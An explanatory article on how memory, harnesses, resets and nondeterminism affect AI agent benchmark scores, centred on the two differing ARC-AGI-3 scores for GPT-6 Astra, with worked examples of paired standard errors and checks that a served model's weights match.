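Larger models performed better over many turns. Models with over 200 billion weights, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still did worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that in-context learning hurts the model here, because the model continues the pattern of wrong sums in its context. Models in the flipped-label experiments also followed bad examples, but the tester had written those examples.

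The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every previous answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to solve the task rather than continue the text. Their software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so they work on each turn more independently. Ordinary models prompted to write out their steps still got worse as the errors increased. Asking models to check their answers helped only partly, but removing the earlier turns reduced the problem.

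Running sums are an artificial task, but Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks, including web shopping. They tested models from 2025 and earlier, and most agents now use reasoning models, which may be much less affected. But even a reasoning model that has written a wrong fact about a database into its notes may reason correctly from that fact and still get the wrong answer.

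Carried-over mistakes also change how evaluators should calculate the margin of error. Each question is a separate trial in a stateless test, but in a stateful test an early mistake can lead to others, so two runs of the same agent may diverge. Five runs of 40 questions produce 200 results but only five independent histories, so evaluators should base the margin of error on the differences between whole runs.

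### A second attempt with feedback

The *Continual Learning Exam* measures improvement on 120 professional tasks with five levels each, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. In one task, the agent first compares two versions of a computer chip's design, then diagnoses a bug, adapts the fixes, checks their security and writes a notice for customers. The agents kept their memories and skills throughout the exam, while their weights stayed frozen.

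Each of 17 combinations of model and harness took the exam twice. In the first trial, the agent could submit once per level and got no diagnostic feedback. In the second, an agent that failed a level was told the area of the problem but not the answer, and could revise and submit once more. The share of levels passed rose for 16 of the 17 combinations, with a median gain of 5.3 percentage points. Claude Code with Opus 5 had the best result in both trials, rising from 42.2% to 47.7%. Sonnet 5 improved more, from 27.0% to 40.2%.

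This gain is not a stateful-minus-stateless gain, because the agents carried experience forward in both trials. Nor does it measure feedback alone. Imagine an agent that learns nothing and passes any level it attempts with a probability of 50%. With two attempts, it passes 75% of the time. Since each level unlocks the next, the share of all levels that it passes rises from

(0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵) / 5 = 19%

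to 46%, the result of the same sum with 0.75. The real gains were much smaller, so most failures can't have been bad luck that another try would put right. But it would take only a small share of such failures to produce some of the 5.3 points. Passing an early level on the second attempt also gives the agent a chance at later levels that it would otherwise have failed automatically.

Chance differences between the trials add to the uncertainty, because each agent took each version only once, in one fixed order. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, two harnesses each passed one fewer first level in the second trial. An additional attempt can't directly lower the number passed, so either the runs differed by chance or the agents had carried forward something unhelpful.

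An evaluator could separate these effects by adding one condition at a time:

| Condition | What it adds |
|---|---|
| One attempt, memory cleared before each task | The baseline |
| Two attempts without feedback, memory cleared | Another try |
| Two attempts with feedback, memory cleared | The feedback |
| Two attempts with feedback, memory kept | Experience from earlier tasks |

The *Continual Learning Exam* recommends comparing the last two rows to isolate what agents retain from task to task. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) likewise proposes matched runs with and without a reset.

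The evaluator also has to decide what a reset should clear. In the exam, files and application records carry over between the levels of a task because later assignments build on them. Deleting them along with the agent's memories would make the later levels harder or impossible. The reset should therefore clear the agent's notes, skills and conversation history before each new task, but keep the working files between levels of the same task.

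## Two scores from the same model on ARC-AGI-3

What the harness keeps can also determine how well an agent does within a single task. In September 2026, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

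### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a successor to the coloured-grid puzzles for which Akyürek, Damani and colleagues trained temporary adapters. In the format described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours each turn and replies with one action (a key press, an undo or a click on a cell). The model isn't told the goal or what the keys do. The first level is easy so that the model can learn the controls, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

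Suppose a model discovers on the first level that the third key makes a blue block slide until it hits a wall. Playing doesn't change the model's weights, so it can use this discovery on the fourth level only if the discovery is still in its context. Otherwise it has to use more moves to learn what the key does again.

The score measures how few moves the model needs. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A model that takes a actions on a level with baseline h scores

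(h / a)²

Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so the model can reason for as long as it likes between them. Later levels count for more. Here is an invented result for a game with five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions:

| Level | Actions taken | Level score, % | Weight | Contribution, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1/15 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 2/15 | 13.3 |
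| 3 | 20 | 25 | 3/15 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 6.25 | 4/15 | 1.7 |
| 5 | Not completed | 0 | 5/15 | 0 |

The model completed four of the five levels but scored only 27% for the game. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, so a completed level is worth at least 4%. A model gets some extra credit for beating the baseline. The paper's formula caps a level's score at 1.15², or about 132%, but its text gives the cap as 115%. The discrepancy affects only how much a fast level can make up for a slow one, because a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

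The scoring rule can also change between two runs. According to ARC Prize's release notes, the baseline used to be the second-best player's action count, and it is now the median player's. If the second-best player took 20 actions on a level and the median player took 30, a model that took 40 would have scored 25% under the old rule and 56% under the new one.

### What each harness kept

Both Astra scores come from runs in which the harness carried information from one turn to the next. The Standard harness keeps the model's visible replies in the context, and the model generates their content. Astra used its replies to keep terse notes. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, that the player was carrying nothing, and the direction the player was facing.

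The Standard harness doesn't keep the model's private reasoning, the text it generates before its reply. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how this affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After each action, the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again. When the conversation grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

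OpenAI retested Sol with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. Because efficiency is squared in the score, a model that completed the same levels could nearly triple its score by becoming 1.7 times as efficient. OpenAI did not publish a separate score for each setting, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

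ARC Prize's second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses the same two features for Astra. These are the results on the 55 games of the Semi-Private set, which ARC Prize keeps unpublished but has to send to the companies whose models it tests:

| Reasoning effort | Standard, % | Provider Adapter, % | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
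| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The headline score of 62.7% came from the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort, while the 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness at high effort. When both harnesses use the same effort setting, the Provider Adapter scores are 36 to 81 points higher, depending on the setting. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, because the lowest Provider Adapter score is 34 points above the highest Standard score.

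Smaller differences in the table are less certain. ARC Prize's testing policy specifies a single run per result, so Astra's 99.9% at high effort may not be a real improvement on its 98.6% at maximum effort. Oddly, the Standard score was also twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize doesn't discuss this, and single runs aren't enough to test it.

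The Provider Adapter runs scored higher than the Standard runs and cost less, at $17,000 to $23,000 each compared with $26,000 to $50,000. In the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. With that harness at maximum effort, Astra also took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

### Which comparison is like for like

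ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the one to compare across companies because every model gets the same minimal interface. The model receives all the information it needs to solve the game and must decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to succeed under these conditions.

The foundation also had an earlier reason to be wary of harnesses. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness built by researchers at Duke raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. The harness's designers had developed their strategies on a few public games, so the high score partly reflected their work. OpenAI's settings, by contrast, are general features that contain no strategy for these games.

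OpenAI argues that its models learned in training to rely on their earlier reasoning and can access it in OpenAI's products. The same interface can suit some models better than others. The Decoder reports a related dispute over whether ARC Prize's July tests used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked some features. The Provider Adapter score is more informative for someone choosing a model to use with OpenAI's own software. The Standard score is more useful for comparing models from different companies, if readers know what the harness discards.

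In its launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company claimed that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. Its results table listed Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, which both come from the Standard harness. In a footnote, OpenAI explained that Astra had used OpenAI's harness with two changed settings, but not that the other models had been without them. The gap between Astra and Sol in that table therefore combines two differences:

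99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2 = 92.1

The first bracket compares two models in the same harness, and the second shows the effect of changing only the harness. Astra's improvement over Sol is very large either way, but about 40% of the gap in the table comes from the change of harness.

The comparison with Claude Opus 5 also mixes effort settings. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the foundation tested that model only at high effort because time was short. Astra leads by 69.7 points in OpenAI's table, by 32.5 when both models use the Standard harness, and by 24.6 when both also use the setting called "high". The last figure is approximate because the two companies may mean different amounts of reasoning by "high".

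The mismatched comparison spread quickly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the technology news site had itself reported 99.9% against 7.8% without mentioning the harness. OpenAI's draft for journalists had listed Astra's score as 98.6%, which matches the Provider Adapter result at maximum effort. TNW also cites Fortune's finding that five scores in the launch post changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Anyone who cites such a post should therefore record the date and time of the copy they used.

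ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that the model is AGI. It now reports scores from both harnesses and labels each score.

Scores also depend on the choice of games. Sol's 13.3% and 38.3% come from the public games, while its 7.8% is the official score. The April paper describes the private games as much harder than the public ones, but ARC Prize's later testing policy describes the public games as harder than the Semi-Private set. OpenAI's estimate that the average human tester scored 48% is also for the public games, so it can't fairly be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

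A harness can even supply knowledge that the model never gathered. Agno, a vendor of agent software, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 on the public games from a cold start and 96.42 with notes from GPT-5.6. If those notes describe the same games, the second score measures how well the model follows a guide rather than how well it explores an unfamiliar game.

### Memory built before or during the tasks

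An agent's score can depend on when its memory is built, even when the memory system stays the same. In *MemTools*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the workflow memory AWM on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulated world. The agent succeeded on 40.30% of the tasks when the software built the memory from a whole batch of task records at once, and on 33.58% when the software built it while the agent worked through the tasks.

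Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole difference to timing, and suggest that frequent small updates can make a memory less useful. A simpler possible explanation is that an agent building its memory as it goes has almost nothing to draw on in the first tasks, so its average can be lower even if every update helps. Plotting the success rate against task position would help to separate these explanations, because harmful updates should lower the later scores.

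The difference could also be partly chance. Both percentages are consistent with a test of 134 tasks, with 54 successes in one run and 45 in the other. If the test was that size, the 6.7-point gap has a standard error of 5.9 points, treating the runs as independent samples. Results for individual tasks might reduce that standard error, but the main comparison gives only the two totals, with no mention of repeated runs. It also has no run without memory, so we can't tell whether the memory helped in either case.

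### Crossing weights with context

When both the weights and the context may have changed, an evaluator can test every combination. Suppose a developer releases a new version of a model together with a set of notes for it to use. The invented scores are:

| Weights | Without the notes, % | With the notes, % |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 62 | 70 |
| New | 63 | 71 |

The developer could announce an improvement of 9 points, from 62% to 71%. In the table, the notes add 8 points to either version, and the new weights add 1 point with or without the notes. So 8 of the 9 points come from the context.

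The two effects are not always additive, as the fine-tuned film-review example showed. If the new model scored 75% with the notes, the notes would raise the score by 8 points with the old weights and by 12 with the new ones, because the new model would use them better. In that case it is best to publish all four scores and not to credit a fixed share of the gain to either cause.

We can arrange the ARC-AGI-3 scores in the same way:

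| Model | Standard, % | Retained reasoning and compaction, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | Only tested on the public games: 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |

The last column has no Semi-Private score for Sol, so we can't tell how far Astra outperforms Sol when both keep their reasoning. We also can't tell whether an older model would gain more or less from the harness than the 37 points Astra gained.

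All other conditions should be the same in the four cells, including limits on turns and tokens. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a recent set of software-exploitation tasks with a limit of 300 turns, and 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. A turn limit could therefore give a new model an advantage just because it finishes in fewer turns.

### The error in a paired comparison

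Suppose that the invented scores come from 400 independent questions, and that every condition used the same ones. The old model without notes answered 248 correctly, and the new model with notes answered 284. Of these questions, 60 went from wrong to right and 24 from right to wrong. The improvement is

(60 − 24) / 400 = 0.09, or 9 points

To find its standard error, we give each question +1 if the model gained it, −1 if the model lost it, and 0 if nothing changed. The average of the squares is 84/400 = 0.21, and subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance:

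0.21 − 0.09² = 0.2019

standard error = √(0.2019 / 400) = 0.0225, or about 2.25 points

The 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so the improvement is 9 points, give or take 4.4. If the two conditions had used different questions, the standard error would have been 3.3 points, because one set might be harder than the other. The evaluator would need more than twice as many questions in each condition for the same precision. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons for this reason.

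Without the notes, the new weights' 1-point advantage is a net gain of four questions. If they got 22 questions right that the old weights got wrong, and 18 wrong that the old weights got right, the standard error by the same calculation is 1.6 points, so the new weights could easily be no better than the old ones. The 8-point gain from the notes is much less likely to be due to chance.

These margins apply only to the notes the evaluator used. If the context were a random set of demonstrations, the margins would also have to include the variance between sets.

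### Why the whole run is the unit to repeat

The formula assumes that the result on one question doesn't affect the next, which isn't true of a stateful agent. If every pair of question-level differences has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)ρ

With 400 questions and a correlation of only 0.02, that factor is about 9. The true standard error would be 6.7 points instead of 2.25, and the 9-point improvement would no longer be statistically significant. Correlations in a real run would vary from pair to pair, and an evaluator can't estimate them reliably from one sequence.

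Miller recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in related groups, such as several about the same passage. The levels within each ARC-AGI-3 game form such a group, because a model must complete each level to reach the next and carries its notes forward. The units to count are therefore the 55 games, not the several hundred levels. This works as long as the model's state is reset before every game. If an agent keeps its memory throughout the test, all the games form one group, and the only remedy is to repeat the whole test.

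Each repetition should start from the same initial state and, where possible, use a new random order of tasks. Suppose that an evaluator runs the agent five times with memory and five times without, pairs the runs by task order, and finds differences of 9, 3, 14, 6 and 13 points. The average difference is 9 points and the standard deviation is 4.6, so the standard error is 4.6 / √5, or 2.1 points. With only five pairs, the 95% margin is 2.8 times the standard error, so the result is 9 points, give or take 5.8. This calculation doesn't use the number of questions in each run, although longer runs may make the five differences more similar.

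Repeating a run is necessary even if the software always picks the most probable token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model the same question 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which most continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

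The researchers traced the differences to the way servers process several users' requests together. The number of requests changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. For example, a computer with limited precision gets 0 for (1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ but 1 for 1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). Such errors are usually tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. When the researchers fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were the same.

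In a game, one different token can mean a different move, and every later frame then differs too. Two runs can therefore diverge early even with identical weights, prompt and settings. Fixing the order of floating-point additions makes a run reproducible, but it doesn't show how much the score would vary with another task order or random seed.

### Checking that the weights match

The comparison also requires the evaluator to know which weights the software ran. For an open model, the evaluator can compute a hash of every weight file, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file changes. Matching hashes mean that the files are the same, for all practical purposes, but different hashes don't prove that the weights differ, because the same weights can be stored in another file format. The evaluator should also hash any adapters and record the numerical precision, since the software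 can alter weights after loading them, as *In-Cell Learning* did.

Evaluators can't access a closed model's files, so they have to start with the version identifier. A dated version name is better than a general one, because the company can point a general name to a newer model at any time. But a name may cover more than one version. OpenAI notes in a footnote to its Astra post that the GPT-5.6 Sol in its API differs slightly from the one in ChatGPT's chat mode.

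The evaluator can also compare the service's outputs with those of a trusted copy of the model, using the test in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). The evaluator sends the same prompts to both many times. If the two models are the same, answers from different sources should resemble each other as closely as answers from one source do. To see how large a difference chance alone would produce, the evaluator mixes the two sets of answers, then repeatedly splits them at random and compares the resulting groups.

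This test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compression or fine-tuning, using an average of ten answers per prompt. Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied it to 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of the services gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights.

The evaluator has no trusted copy of a closed model, but can save its answers on the day of the first run and compare them with new ones later. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a newer method that requests only a single token and compares the average probabilities that the service reports for it. In tests, the method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, but it works only if the service reveals those probabilities.

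A statistical difference doesn't prove that the weights changed, because a hidden instruction or a watermark can also alter the answers. A test that finds no difference can miss a change that is too small to detect with that number of samples or that affects other kinds of prompt. The evaluator should run these checks with the same short prompts each time and without the harness, so that a change in the harness doesn't look like a change in the model.

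### What to report

ARC Prize publishes its testing code, its model settings and replays of the games, so readers can see most of the conditions behind the two Astra scores. The budget is less clear. The testing policy limits a run to $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs in the table cost more than that. For any comparison between two runs, a report should include:

- Weights: file hashes, or the exact version identifier and test date, along with any adapters.
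- Context: the full prompt, the demonstrations and the tools available.
- Resets: what the software clears, and when.
- Order: the sequence of tasks and how the evaluator chose it.
- Memory: what the harness keeps, summarises or discards, including private reasoning.
- Budget: the reasoning effort, the number of attempts, and the limits on actions, tokens and cost.
- Repeats: the number of complete runs and the score of each.
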